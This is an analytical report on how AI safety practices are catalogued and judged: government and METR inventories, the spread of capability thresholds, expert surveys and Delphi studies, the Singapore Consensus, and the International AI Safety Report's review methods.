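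A later report, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), assesses how well governments, rather than developers, have prepared for frontier AI. It measures 24 countries on 22 indicators, using public information collected up to 31 August 2026. It found that fewer than 30% of the countries had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. An appendix gives the indicators and the method, so readers can check how that figure was produced. Readers cannot check the UK list in this way, although the UK government was working to a summit deadline and made no numerical claims.

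### Four other inventories

Other bodies have made similar lists but chose their material differently. The UK's institute, AISI, returned to the subject in February 2025 with *Emerging Practices in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson, 2025). The paper covers how to write an effective safety framework, a much narrower subject than everything a developer might do to be safe. It collects ideas from companies, governments and researchers and groups them under risk assessment, risk reduction and governance. Like the 2023 list, it describes the practices as "emerging", and it is meant as a starting point for discussion.

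#### METR's count

METR, which isn't a government body, provides the counts that the UK's lists lack. It checked each of the twelve safety frameworks that developers had published by December 2025 for nine elements. It quotes passages from the frameworks, so readers can judge whether it classified them fairly.

All twelve frameworks include safeguards for released models, some form of accountability and a plan for updates. Eleven cover the security of model weights. Nine contain capability thresholds, nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development. Only seven commit the developer to *full elicitation*, which means testing a model in a way that doesn't underestimate what it can do. This gap is worrying because a threshold won't trigger safeguards if a weak test makes the model look less capable than it is.

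METR's original 2024 edition covered three frameworks, all of which had capability thresholds. By December 2025, nine of twelve frameworks had them, and those of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA did not. Because the number rose while the share fell from 100% to 75%, the count could be quoted to show either growing or weakening agreement. It also leaves out eight companies that had promised to publish a framework but had not yet done so.

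A written policy is also weak evidence of what a company does. Eleven of the twelve frameworks cover the security of model weights, but a November update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study that found companies had the worst record on model weight security among their earlier voluntary promises. Companies may have improved by the time they published their frameworks, but METR's count can't show whether they did.

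#### Reports from developers

Under the OECD's reporting framework for the G7 code, which came out of a series of talks called the Hiroshima AI Process, developers answer a common set of questions and the OECD publishes the answers. Developers can use their answers to describe internal procedures that their published policies leave out. But careless developers can choose not to take part, and those that do take part decide how to describe themselves, so the answers are likely to give a flattering picture of the industry.

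#### China's list of risks and countermeasures

Two bodies under China's internet regulator released the country's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 in September 2025. They were TC260, a committee that writes many of China's technical standards for AI, and the national computer emergency response centre. Contributors included research laboratories, universities and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei, according to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025).

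The Chinese experts matched nearly thirty risks with technical countermeasures. They proposed keeping sensitive material out of the training data because terrorists could learn about weapons from a model. They also proposed circuit breakers and "one-click control" in extreme situations, in case people could lose control of an AI system. A measure can be listed even if no developer has tried it.

Unlike a survey of developers, this method can expose a risk that no company is dealing with. But it can also produce entries that contain no practical guidance. For flaws that spread from openly published models into products built on them, the framework's main advice is to strengthen the assessment of such flaws. Sheehan and Singer found this unsatisfying, understandably, since a developer couldn't tell from it what to do differently.

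The framework also has five grades of risk, from low to extremely serious. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, the grade depends on where people use the AI system, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it. A moderately capable system in a power station could therefore receive a higher grade than a more capable one that helps people write poems. The developers' capability thresholds are based more on what the model can do than on where people use it.

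The framework isn't binding, but China may turn it into rules quickly. Sheehan and Singer note that TC260 released the first version in 2024 and drafted a plan for technical standards four months later. Ten days after releasing version 2.0, it invited organisations to help write a standard for grading risks.

| Inventory | Source of the items | What gets an item in | What readers get |
|---|---|---|---|
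| UK list, 2023 | Companies, academics and civil society | Not disclosed | Nine processes, mostly without a record of who uses them |
| Buhl and colleagues, 2025 | Companies, governments and researchers | It helps in writing a safety framework | Emerging practices in three areas |
| METR, December 2025 | Twelve published frameworks | It is a common element of the frameworks | A count, with quotations |
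| OECD reporting framework | Developers' own answers | A developer takes part and reports it | Company descriptions in a common format |
| China's Framework 2.0 | Experts from government bodies, universities and companies | It addresses a risk that the experts identified | Nearly thirty risks, with countermeasures |

The lists can differ without either being wrong. The Chinese framework could include a practice that nobody uses, which wouldn't appear in METR's count. METR's count would be high for a practice that every company uses because it's cheap, even if it addressed no serious risk.

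### How capability thresholds spread

Capability thresholds now appear in company policies, government documents and law. Their history shows how an idea can seem to gain support each time someone writes it down.

METR introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023, when it was still part of the Alignment Research Center. Anthropic published the first one that September, and it included capability thresholds. The UK government was preparing its list at the time and published it five weeks later, with risk thresholds under the first of its nine headings.

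The people who came up with the idea of thresholds had contact with the list before it was published. The UK Government thanked the Alignment Research Center for its contribution, and Anthropic was one of the companies that saw the document in advance. Officials should talk to the people who invented a practice they want to understand, but this contact means the list was not independent confirmation that thresholds were a good idea.

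More developers followed, particularly after companies promised at the 2024 Seoul summit to publish safety frameworks. OpenAI's later framework has "High" and "Critical" thresholds. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "Critical Capability Levels", and Amazon calls its own "Critical Capability Thresholds". By the end of 2025, the EU's code of practice and a California law also included thresholds, and METR, which had helped come up with the idea, had counted them in nine company policies.

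It's hard to tell from the order of events alone how much of this the UK list caused. Developers may have copied Anthropic, responded to the Seoul summit or decided for themselves that thresholds were sensible.

### Circular support

*Circular support* occurs when a government lists a practice because developers use it, and developers then cite the list to justify the practice. Each side treats the other's endorsement as evidence, although neither has tested the practice.

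Suppose three developers adopt capability thresholds because the idea sounds reasonable, and a government then describes thresholds as an emerging practice. Six more developers read the government's list, adopt thresholds too, and say in their policies that this is in line with government thinking. A second government counts nine developers and concludes that there is strong industry agreement, though nobody has learned anything new about whether thresholds prevent harm.

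It is a mistake to count the nine developers as nine separate judgements. Their agreement would be strong evidence if each had reached its view independently, but a developer that copies a practice from another adds no judgement of its own.

The first half of the circle is well documented for capability thresholds. When the UK Government published the list, it pointed out that developers were already practising capability scaling. The second half is less well documented. The closest case comes from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body. To show that safety frameworks matter, its *Issue Brief* points out that both government and industry recognised their importance in the Seoul commitments. Developers themselves signed those commitments, which are separate from the UK list. The reasoning is still similar, because the industry body supports a practice by citing an agreement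 that its own members helped to make.

The same thing can happen between countries. Chinese and British experts both suggested removing weapons information from training data. If they had each arrived at this practice without reading the other's work, their agreement would be good evidence that it is at least sensible. But an expert whom China Daily quoted on Framework 2.0 described China as "further aligning with international norms", so some of the agreement may come from copying.

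Thresholds may still work well even if they spread by imitation, since engineers often copy good designs.

Governments can avoid relying on circular support by looking for evidence other than endorsements. A little such evidence exists for thresholds, since developers' responses to the models that crossed them suggest that thresholds can change what a company does. Better evidence would show that the developer noticed the danger in time and that the new protections worked. Governments could also make circular support easier to spot by recording where each idea came from, when developers adopted it and whether anyone has tested it.

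### The case for making lists anyway

The best argument for inventories is that they give outsiders shared terms for comparing companies, which is useful even if the listed practices are unproven. Without the UK's nine headings, one company might have published a long essay on its values and another a technical description of its filters, and a reader would have struggled to compare them. The headings also make a missing answer easy to see. Researchers later used the UK list this way in a rapid review of whether developers were meeting it.

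Outsiders can also use a list to ask companies awkward questions. By METR's count, three companies had frameworks without capability thresholds. A journalist or a member of parliament can ask those companies what they use instead. The question is fair even if thresholds turn out to be flawed, because a company may have a better method or none at all.

However, using the same terms has not yet led companies to measure things the same way. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites an Oxford comparison which found that the frameworks increasingly share an overall structure but often differ in their terms and in how specific they are. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also notes that companies differ in how they define their thresholds, how often they test and how much safety margin they leave.

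The thresholds for biological weapons show how much these differences matter. In the versions METR quotes, OpenAI's "High" threshold covers a model that gives meaningful help to a "novice", which it defines as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Microsoft describes someone with an education in science or engineering as "medium-skilled". So the two companies may be worried about much the same person but use different words.

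Developers also need a baseline for judging how much a model helps. OpenAI compares the model with the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind compares it with having no generative AI. Both companies have a threshold for biological weapons, but a reader can't easily tell which is stricter.

A threshold passes the UK's 2023 test if several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had reached it. Words like "meaningful" and "significantly" leave a lot of room for disagreement. Microsoft defends using descriptions instead of numbers by saying that the science is young and the company needs flexibility. That's a reasonable argument, but the same flexibility could help a company that wants to avoid admitting that its model has reached a threshold.

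A list that records only what developers already do also can't show how much they are all leaving out. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades the frameworks against outside criteria. A developer that copied the leading practice of each of its peers would still earn only about half the available marks. The marks depend on the graders' view of what a good framework contains, but the result supports the UK's decision to include proposals from outside the industry. The UK's list would have been even more useful if the government had identified which of those proposals no developer had tried.

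## What expert surveys and consensus statements show

A practice inventory can show that most developers test their models before release, but not whether people who study AI risk think the tests are worth doing. To find out, governments and researchers use one-off surveys, repeated anonymous surveys known as Delphi studies, and statements that a group of experts drafts together.

### How each method handles disagreement

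Suppose ten experts consider whether developers should give outside testers 90 days with every new model. Six say yes and four say no.

In a *one-off survey*, each expert answers alone and the researchers publish the result. If six of ten experts favour a proposal on outside testing, readers can see that the experts disagree, but they may not learn why. The four who said no may think that testers need less time than proposed, or that outside testing is useless.

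In a *Delphi study*, researchers show all ten experts the spread of answers and the anonymous reasons for them, then ask the question again. An expert who misread the question or overlooked an objection can change their answer, and anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous professor. After two or three rounds, the vote may be eight to two. The two who joined the majority may have seen a better argument, or they may have just conformed.

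For a *consensus statement*, a small group writes a draft, other experts comment, and the drafters revise the text until nearly everyone can accept it. They might replace "90 days" with "adequate time". All ten experts can accept that wording, and so can a developer that allows three days. Readers of the statement can't tell that the experts still disagree about the 90 days.

### The 2023 survey

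Six months before the Bletchley summit, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, asked experts what developers should do. They hoped their findings, reported in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, would help best practices emerge and eventually inform standards and law.

The researchers invited 92 experts and received 51 replies. They used a *purposive sample*, choosing people for their knowledge instead of drawing names at random. Of those who replied, 25 worked for developers, 13 in academia and 13 in civil society.

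Respondents rated 50 statements about what "AGI labs", such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, should do, on a scale from -2 ("strongly disagree") to 2 ("strongly agree"). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks.

On average, 85.2% of respondents agreed with each statement, and the mean score was 1.39. Agreement reached 98% for several practices, including risk assessments before release, tests for dangerous capabilities, third-party audits and red teaming.

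Notifying other developers before releasing a powerful model received the least support, with a mean score of 0.4. About 42% of respondents were in favour, 13% disagreed, 29% were neutral and 16% didn't know. It was the only one of the 50 practices without majority support. Respondents also gave only mild support to letting researchers from rival developers examine a model before release (0.7) and to not releasing models far more capable than any existing ones (0.6).

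Developers' own staff were the most enthusiastic group, with a mean score of 1.54, compared with 1.36 in civil society and 1.16 among academics. Schuett and colleagues reported that the gaps between developers' staff and the other groups were statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce them. However, their test must have compared individual ratings rather than people, because the statistic they report for staff and academics is about a thousand times larger than 25 staff and 13 academics could produce. Each person supplied about 45 ratings, and someone who likes one safety practice will tend to like others, so the result is less certain than it looks. The researchers found no significant difference between the groups on any single practice.

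### How much 98% agreement proves

If 50 of 51 people agree with a statement, the share is 98%. With so few people, the share among all experts could be somewhat different, even if the researchers had drawn the 51 at random. The simplest formula for the margin of error gives a range of 94% to 102%, but a share can't exceed 100%, so statisticians prefer the Wilson interval for shares this close to the limit. Here it runs from about 90% to 99.7%. If researchers drew many random samples, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true share.

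But the researchers didn't draw the names at random, so the interval is weak evidence about experts in general. Suppose there are 1,000 experts in the world and 600 of them support audits. If the researchers mostly know supporters, they could easily find 50 supporters among 51 respondents. Recruiting more people in the same way would narrow the interval but wouldn't correct this bias.

The 41 of 92 invited experts who didn't reply add to the uncertainty. If all of them opposed audits, support among those invited would be 54%, and if all of them supported audits, it would be 99%. Both extremes are unlikely, but the replies alone can't rule out any figure in between, even for the researchers' own list of experts. Schuett and colleagues acknowledged that they had probably favoured experts they already knew, and that those who replied may have differed from those who didn't.

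### What the questions left out

None of the 50 statements mentioned a price, so respondents could support audits, background checks, a chief risk officer and military-grade security without considering what a developer would have to give up to pay for them. They also did not have to choose between practices. Many of the scores were high and close together, so the survey would be a poor guide for a developer that had the money and staff for only ten of the 50 and had to choose among them.

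The wording was also very general. The whole statement on audits was "AGI labs should commission third-party model audits before deploying powerful models." A respondent who imagined a three-month inspection by auditors who could block the release could strongly agree, and so could one who imagined a one-week test by a firm that the developer had chosen and paid. Respondents might also have had different dates in mind, because the researchers didn't specify whether developers should start now or when they got close to AGI.

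Schuett and colleagues suspected that this abstract wording had raised the level of agreement, and called it "a feature, not a bug". They planned to find out which ideas had broad support and leave the details to later work. This order made sense in early 2023, when developers had published little about their practices, but the cost and value of an audit depend almost entirely on the details.

Respondents also answered quickly, taking a median of 11 minutes for the whole survey, or roughly 15 seconds per rating. The researchers didn't ask for reasons, so they couldn't tell a considered judgement from a general feeling that safety is good. Every statement was a proposal for developers to be more careful or more open, so anyone inclined to agree with statements in general would push up all the scores. Respondents did suggest another 50 practices that the researchers had missed.

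### Surveys that ask harder questions

Later researchers tried to fix some of these problems. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked whether measures would reduce particular risks. They invited 303 specialists in subjects such as AI safety, weapons, critical infrastructure and discrimination, and 76 replied. Each respondent rated 27 measures against four kinds of risk named in the EU's AI Act.

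Support varied more than in 2023. Depending on the risk, 62% to 87% of experts agreed that third-party audits before release would reduce it, and 70% to 91% agreed that sharing reports of safety incidents would. Different people were answering a narrower question than in 2023, so the results don't necessarily show that experts had become more sceptical. Someone can think that developers should commission audits and still doubt that audits would do much to protect elections.

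Respondents also had to pick the ten measures that would work best in combination, and almost two-thirds included third-party audits. The researchers named eight priority measures, partly because more than 40% of respondents had picked each of them. That threshold is low, since someone picking ten of the 27 measures at random would include any given measure 37% of the time. Support for audits is well above chance, but support just over 40% is hard to distinguish from random choice.

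Uuk and colleagues told respondents to assume that the law required each measure, that developers carried it out well and that a competent regulator supervised them. The answers help identify promising measures, but a practice that developers can easily do badly would look better in the survey than in real life. The researchers also left out costs, and warned that a respondent who thought a measure would work didn't necessarily want anyone to adopt it.

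The list of measures wasn't independent of earlier work either. Going by the sources the researchers cite, 21 of the 27 measures came at least partly from the 2023 survey or the UK's 2023 list. A practice missing from both was therefore less likely to reach the later respondents, who could only rate the listed measures or suggest additions.

#### Adding a budget

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked experts to rate areas of safety research from 1 to 5 on whether solving an area's main problems would greatly reduce the risk of severe harm, and on whether an extra $10 million over two years would lead to measurable progress. They ranked the areas by multiplying the two average scores.

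Experts rated eight areas, including several kinds of security engineering, as highly important but unlikely to make enough progress with the given budget. If they had rated only importance, those areas would have looked like good candidates for a small grant.

However, the survey covered 105 areas, and only 53 of the 515 people invited responded. The top area, on how new abilities emerge as developers build larger models, came first because all three people who rated its importance gave it a 5. If one of them had given it a 4, its score would have dropped from 21.25 to 19.83 and it would have come third. The fourth-ranked area, on monitoring AI agents, had nine ratings on each question, so its high ranking is arguably more reliable. O'Brien and colleagues advised readers to treat the results as directional.

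#### Estimating an effect

Experts can also estimate how much a measure would help. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters to estimate the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. The institute then asked how various safeguards would change the risk.

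This format requires experts to be more specific than "strongly agree". Two people may both support a safeguard even though one expects it to halve the risk and the other expects it to make almost no difference. The numbers are still opinions, and nobody can check an estimate of 0.3% a year by waiting a few years to see whether an epidemic happens.

#### Asking more than once

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study with 272 experts. In September 2025, the experts rated 24 AI risks and who was responsible for dealing with them. In October and November, they saw charts of everyone's answers along with anonymous comments, and could change their ratings.

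The researchers set a strict rule for consensus on responsibility and on different groups' vulnerability. At least 90% of answers had to be within one point of the median, and more than 60% had to be exactly on it. Vulnerability ratings met this rule in 81% of cases where the median was "extremely vulnerable", but in only 14% where it was "moderately vulnerable".

Saeri and colleagues concluded that experts agree most about extremes, but the 60% threshold for agreement may explain part of the difference. If the median is 5, the top score, at least half the answers must be 5, which is already close to the threshold, whereas if the median is 3, far fewer than half the answers might be 3.

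The researchers also looked at what kind of disagreement remained. Disagreement about who is vulnerable to a risk is mostly about facts, so a government can commission research that could reduce it. Disagreement about who is responsible is mostly about values. For example, more data won't settle whether a company that rents out computers should answer for what its customers' AI agents do, so a government has to make a political decision.

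Of the 272 experts, 58 didn't complete all three rounds. If people who disagree with the majority are more likely to drop out, agreement will rise even when nobody changes their mind.

The Delphi study doesn't show which practices work. The experts gave lower estimates of the likelihood of catastrophe for a future with "pragmatic mitigations" than for business as usual. For dangerous capabilities, the average five-year estimate fell from about 21% to 12%. But the researchers described those mitigations in a single sentence, so each expert may have imagined different ones. The researchers recommended a separate Delphi study to assess the measures.

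| Study | Who answered | What they rated | Choices and costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schuett and colleagues | 51 of 92 invited | Whether developers should follow 50 practices | No choice required; no costs |
| Uuk and colleagues | 76 of 303 invited | Whether 27 measures would reduce four kinds of risk | Respondents picked ten; no costs |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 53 of 515 invited | The importance of 105 research areas and the chance of progress | A budget of $10 million for each area |
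| Saeri and colleagues | 272, of whom 214 finished | The severity of 24 risks, and who is vulnerable or responsible | Respondents didn't rate individual practices |

### The Singapore Consensus

A committee of eight scientists, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Dawn Song, wrote the first draft of *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). They combined proposals from the International AI Safety Report with lists of research priorities from developers, governments and academics. They sent the draft to everyone attending a conference in Singapore on 26 April 2025, where more than 100 people from 11 countries discussed it. The committee revised the text over several rounds of written and spoken comments, aiming to keep the points of broad agreement.

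The contributors came from competing companies and countries, and included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and researchers from Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. They took part as individuals, so their participation doesn't commit their employers to anything. The published account of the process mentions comments and revisions but no vote, so the people listed may not support every sentence.

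The consensus statement groups the technical problems that need research under assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling systems after release. For example, researchers need better ways to turn their findings into tests that different organisations can use. The statement leaves out policy research, and says that technical solutions are necessary but not sufficient for safety.

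This narrow scope helps explain how rivals could agree. The drafters compared some safety research to the information that Boeing and Airbus share about aviation safety, which helps both companies and gives neither much of an advantage. Many contributors also work on these problems and would benefit from more funding. A statement that developers must delay their models would have been harder to agree on, because delays would cost some contributors' employers money.

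The document lists problems that scientists haven't solved, so citing it as support for existing practices would be a mistake. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an update with contributors from 13 countries, describes the auditing of AI as "developing but still immature". This is consistent with the 98% support for audits in the 2023 survey, since people can want developers to commission audits and still think that auditors need better methods. But a government that cited only the survey would give a misleading impression of how well audits work.

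A companion report on practices, published with the 2026 update, sets out ten principles for managing AI agents. They include *least privilege* (giving an agent only the access it needs for its task) and *interruptibility* (ensuring that people can stop it). The report draws on information from leading developers about their practices. According to the report, the evidence and practices behind the principles vary considerably in maturity. Methods for managing many interacting agents are among the least developed.

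### The argument from consensus

People often cite expert agreement as a reason to adopt a practice. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. Experts in AI safety know which practices reduce harm.
2. These experts agree that developers should use a particular practice, such as third-party audits.
3. When people who know a subject agree about it, they are probably right.
4. Therefore, the practice is sound.

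The argument from expert agreement works well in some fields. If 50 structural engineers agree that a bridge needs another support, the builders should add one. Engineers have seen bridges stand and fall, and they have tested the materials. Each premise of the argument is weaker for AI safety experts.

#### Whether the experts know

People become good judges partly by finding out when they are wrong. A weather forecaster who predicts rain learns the next day whether it rained, but an expert who recommends a board risk committee may never learn whether it prevented a disaster.

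One recent trial gave experts that kind of feedback. The organisation Active Site gave randomly chosen participants access to language models to test whether the models improved their laboratory skills. Before the results came out, specialists in biosecurity and virology tried to predict them, as did superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate predictions. The superforecasters did better, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

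The trial gives a reason to doubt that deep knowledge of a subject is enough to predict accurately how AI will affect it. But it was only one trial, and predicting an experiment's result is different from judging a safety practice. A virologist who is poor at estimating how much novices will improve may still be excellent at spotting a dangerous request that a filter should block.

Experts also know more about some practices than others. Red teamers learn within minutes whether an attack on a model has worked, so their views on how to find weaknesses are based on plenty of experience. Nobody has comparable experience of pausing the development of a dangerous model across a whole industry.

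#### Whether the experts agree

Surveys show agreement only among the people who answered, and researchers choose whom to ask. In 2023, Schuett and colleagues mainly sought people with a record in AGI safety and governance. They suggested that future surveys include safety engineers and experts from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, who might have been less impressed by some of the practices or known better versions of them.

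People who choose to study AI risk are likely to be more worried about it than other AI researchers. Saeri and colleagues name this as a limitation of their study, because experts could nominate themselves and mostly rated risks in their own fields. Surveying only worried people is a particular problem when the question is whether a precaution's benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

Even when experts do agree, they may agree on very little. The 2023 respondents agreed on the word "audit", but if asked who should pay the auditors, they might have given several different answers.

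#### Whether their agreement is evidence

Like agreement among developers, agreement among experts counts for more when they reach their views separately. Suppose 51 experts answer a yes-or-no question and each has a 60% chance of being right. If their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 93% of the time. The French mathematician Condorcet worked out this effect in the eighteenth century. But if all 51 took their answer from the same article, the majority will be right only as often as the article is. And if their errors are independent but each expert has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority will be right just 7% of the time.

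Real experts are somewhere between these extremes. When researchers average numerical estimates from *n* experts whose errors have an average correlation of *r*, the group is worth about *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent experts, by a standard formula. With 51 experts and a modest correlation of 0.2, that comes to about five. Nobody has measured the correlation among AI safety experts, so this figure only illustrates how quickly shared errors can reduce the benefit of a large group.

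Some correlation is likely because the field is small, and its members read the same papers and move between the same organisations. Some people also took part in several of these exercises, so a government could easily count their support twice. Stuart Russell and Chris Meserole answered the 2023 survey and later contributed to both versions of the Singapore Consensus. By then Meserole worked for the developers' Frontier Model Forum.

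Respondents' employment may also affect their answers. About half of the 2023 respondents worked for developers, and their average score was higher. This might mean that people who understand the technology best see the most value in safety practices. It might also be because some developers already followed several of the listed practices, such as red teaming, so their staff could endorse those without their employers having to do more.

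The scores for practices that would restrict developers give some support to the explanation that developers' staff answered out of self-interest. Developers' staff gave a mean score of 1.4 to pausing when a model shows dangerous capabilities, compared with 1.9 among the other respondents. They gave 0.5 to notifying a government before release, while academics gave 1.5. But they also scored letting rivals examine their models higher than academics did (1.2 compared with 0.3), which is hard to explain as self-interest. With such small groups, any of these differences could be due to chance.

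Expert surveys and consensus statements are most useful as evidence when people support something against their own interests. A developer's employee who favours a strict outside audit is more convincing than one who favours a practice the company already follows. An auditing firm's support for compulsory audits should count for less, because the firm would gain business from them.

### Judgement when nobody can see the outcome

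Defenders of expert surveys can accept most of these criticisms and still ask what a government should use instead. Nobody can yet observe whether a practice has prevented a catastrophe, and an official who has to decide on audits this year can't wait for that evidence. Without a survey, the official would rely on instinct or on whichever experts and companies happened to get a meeting. Saeri and colleagues make a similar case for the Delphi method, which they consider well suited to AI because data on many of the risks is scarce and the technology changes quickly.

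Outsiders can check a well-documented survey in ways they can't check an official's private conversations. They can see who answered, what the question was and how many people disagreed. They can also find the flaws, as they can with the 2023 survey, which includes its statements and a discussion of its sample's limits.

The reply justifies consulting experts, but it doesn't show how much weight to give their views. Near-unanimous support is a good reason to take a practice seriously and test it early, but a weaker reason to make it compulsory, especially if the experts never considered the cost. Disagreement can be more useful than agreement because it shows officials where they need more evidence or a clearer question.

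Surveys could also help experts become better judges. A government testing institute could describe a specific audit, such as two weeks of work by ten outsiders with full access to a model, and ask 50 experts how many serious flaws it would find that the developer had missed. The institute could then run the audit and count those flaws. After ten audits, it would know which experts had predicted well and how many missed flaws the audits had found.

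## How expert panels review the evidence

In an *evidence review*, experts have to say which research supports a claim and how firmly, whereas in a survey they can support a practice such as outside audits without citing any study that shows it works. Reviews can therefore reveal weaknesses in popular practices. Nearly all the experts in the 2023 survey wanted developers to test models for dangerous capabilities before release, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that results from pre-release tests don't reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the real world. Developers may still be right to run the tests, but a government that relies on them needs to know about this weakness.

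How far to trust an expert panel's finding depends on how the reviewers chose their evidence and who could change their text. Two international panels now review AI research for governments. Both work somewhat differently from the UN's climate panel, which people often cite as their model.

### The steps of a systematic review

The strictest kind of evidence review is the *systematic review*, which is common in medicine. Its purpose is to let a second team check the work or repeat it. Suppose a government wants to know whether filters stop people from getting weapons instructions out of AI models. The reviewers would work through five steps:

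1. *Fix the question.* They decide which models, filters and attackers count, and what they will measure, such as the share of attacks that succeed. They publish this plan before they start, so that they can't quietly change the question to suit the answer.
2. *Publish the search.* They list the databases, search terms and dates they used. They also look for unpublished work, because researchers are more likely to publish a filter that worked than one that failed.
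3. *Apply inclusion rules.* They might accept only studies that tested the same model with and without the filter. Two people usually check each study separately, and the team records why it left studies out.
4. *Grade the quality.* A study in which the filter's maker chose the attacks gets a lower grade than one in which outsiders chose them. The reviewers also grade the evidence as a whole. Ten careful studies of an old model may be a poor guide to a new one.
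5. *Combine the results.* If the studies are similar enough, the reviewers average them and give more weight to the more precise ones.

Reviewers often weight each study in the average by 1/SE², where SE is the standard error, a measure of how much the result could vary by chance. Suppose one study finds that a filter cuts the success rate of attacks by 80 percentage points, with a standard error of 10, and another finds a cut of 50 points, with a standard error of 5. The second study gets four times the weight, so the average is 56 points. But if the two studies tested very different filters, 56 points may not describe the effect of either one, and the reviewers would do better to report the results separately and explain why they differ.

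A full systematic review often takes more than a year, and by then developers may have replaced the models that the studies tested. A panel that covers everything from cyberattacks to jobs also can't run a separate systematic review for each question. The five steps are still a useful checklist, because they show where a faster review has relied on its authors' judgement.

### What the climate panel adds

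The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has reviewed climate research for governments since 1988. Its authors cover far too many questions to do a systematic review of each, so they use two other procedures to make their conclusions clear and acceptable.

IPCC authors use a fixed vocabulary to express confidence in their findings. They rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high, then combine the two ratings into one of five levels of confidence, from "very low" to "very high". Where they can estimate a probability, they use words with set meanings. "Likely" means a chance of at least 66%, and "very likely" means at least 90%.

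Rating evidence separately from agreement would be useful in AI safety, though different authors could still rate the same evidence differently. The 98% support for third-party audits in the 2023 survey would count as high agreement, but the evidence that audits prevent harm would count as limited because few studies have examined it. A panel therefore couldn't give that claim the top level of confidence.

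The second procedure is government approval. After several rounds of comments on the drafts, government representatives meet the authors and go through the Summary for Policymakers line by line until they all accept it. The authors can refuse wording that contradicts the full report, which governments don't edit line by line. *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) calls this approval process the IPCC's sharpest independence problem.

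### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at the 2023 Bletchley summit asked for a shared scientific assessment of advanced AI, and the UK commissioned it. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the work. His team began with the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), which described research on general-purpose AI as "not yet settled science". The first full edition followed in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

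#### Who wrote the 2026 edition

A team of more than 30 people wrote the report, and over 100 experts contributed. Outside specialists commented on early drafts. The writers then sent a combined draft to an advisory panel, a group of senior researchers, and reviewers from companies and civil society.

Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated one member of the advisory panel. The nominees don't have to be diplomats. Australia nominated Liming Zhu, a research director at its national science agency. China nominated a member, but the United States, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based, isn't on the list. American academics helped write the report, so it lacks US government involvement more than US expertise.

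The nominees could comment but, unlike governments at an IPCC meeting, couldn't block a sentence. The writers had "full discretion" over the content and used the comments they thought appropriate. Bengio was ultimately responsible for the result.

The writers weren't entirely separate from government, though. The report's secretariat is in AISI, with more staff at Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. The Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report describes AISI's role as operational support. AISI also does its own research on safeguards and testing, so it helps run a review of a field it works in.

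The report lists eighteen companies as industry reviewers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta. These companies can correct factual mistakes about their models that few outsiders would notice, but they also have an interest in how the report describes their safeguards. The list shows who had a chance to comment, but readers would need to see the comments to know whether any company softened a finding.

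#### How the writers treated their sources

The second edition, from 2026, uses scientific, technical and economic evidence published before December 2025. It is limited to "emerging risks", meaning risks that arise from the most advanced AI capabilities. The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. The reduced coverage of these subjects in 2026 isn't evidence that the risks have become smaller.

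The references include journal articles, *preprints* (papers released before formal peer review) and documents from AI companies. An asterisk marks a source if an AI company published it or if more than half its authors work for one. This helps readers see at once whether a reassuring claim about a safeguard came from the company that sells it.

A count of asterisks would be a poor measure of how much the writers relied on companies for their conclusions about safety. Of the first 50 references, 33 have an asterisk, but 31 of those only identify examples of AI systems, such as GPT-5. The writers also seem to have missed some cases. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most current models, has no asterisk, although most of its authors worked at Google. And an asterisk shows where a claim came from, but not how much the writers discounted it.

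Preprints have no such mark, so readers have to recognise them from the reference itself. That matters less in computer science than it would in medicine, because AI researchers publish much of their best work as preprints, but readers still have to judge which ones to trust.

#### How they recorded doubt and disagreement

The writers explain that the evidence is much stronger for some risks than others. They describe it as robust for harms from AI-generated media and weaknesses in computer security. For risks from future capabilities, they relied more on theory, modelling and laboratory studies. Each section also lists gaps that researchers could fill.

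When there is disagreement, the writers often set out the competing views. They report that some economists expect new work to make up for job losses, while others expect significantly lower employment and wages. On cyberattacks, they write that it remains uncertain whether attackers or defenders will benefit more.

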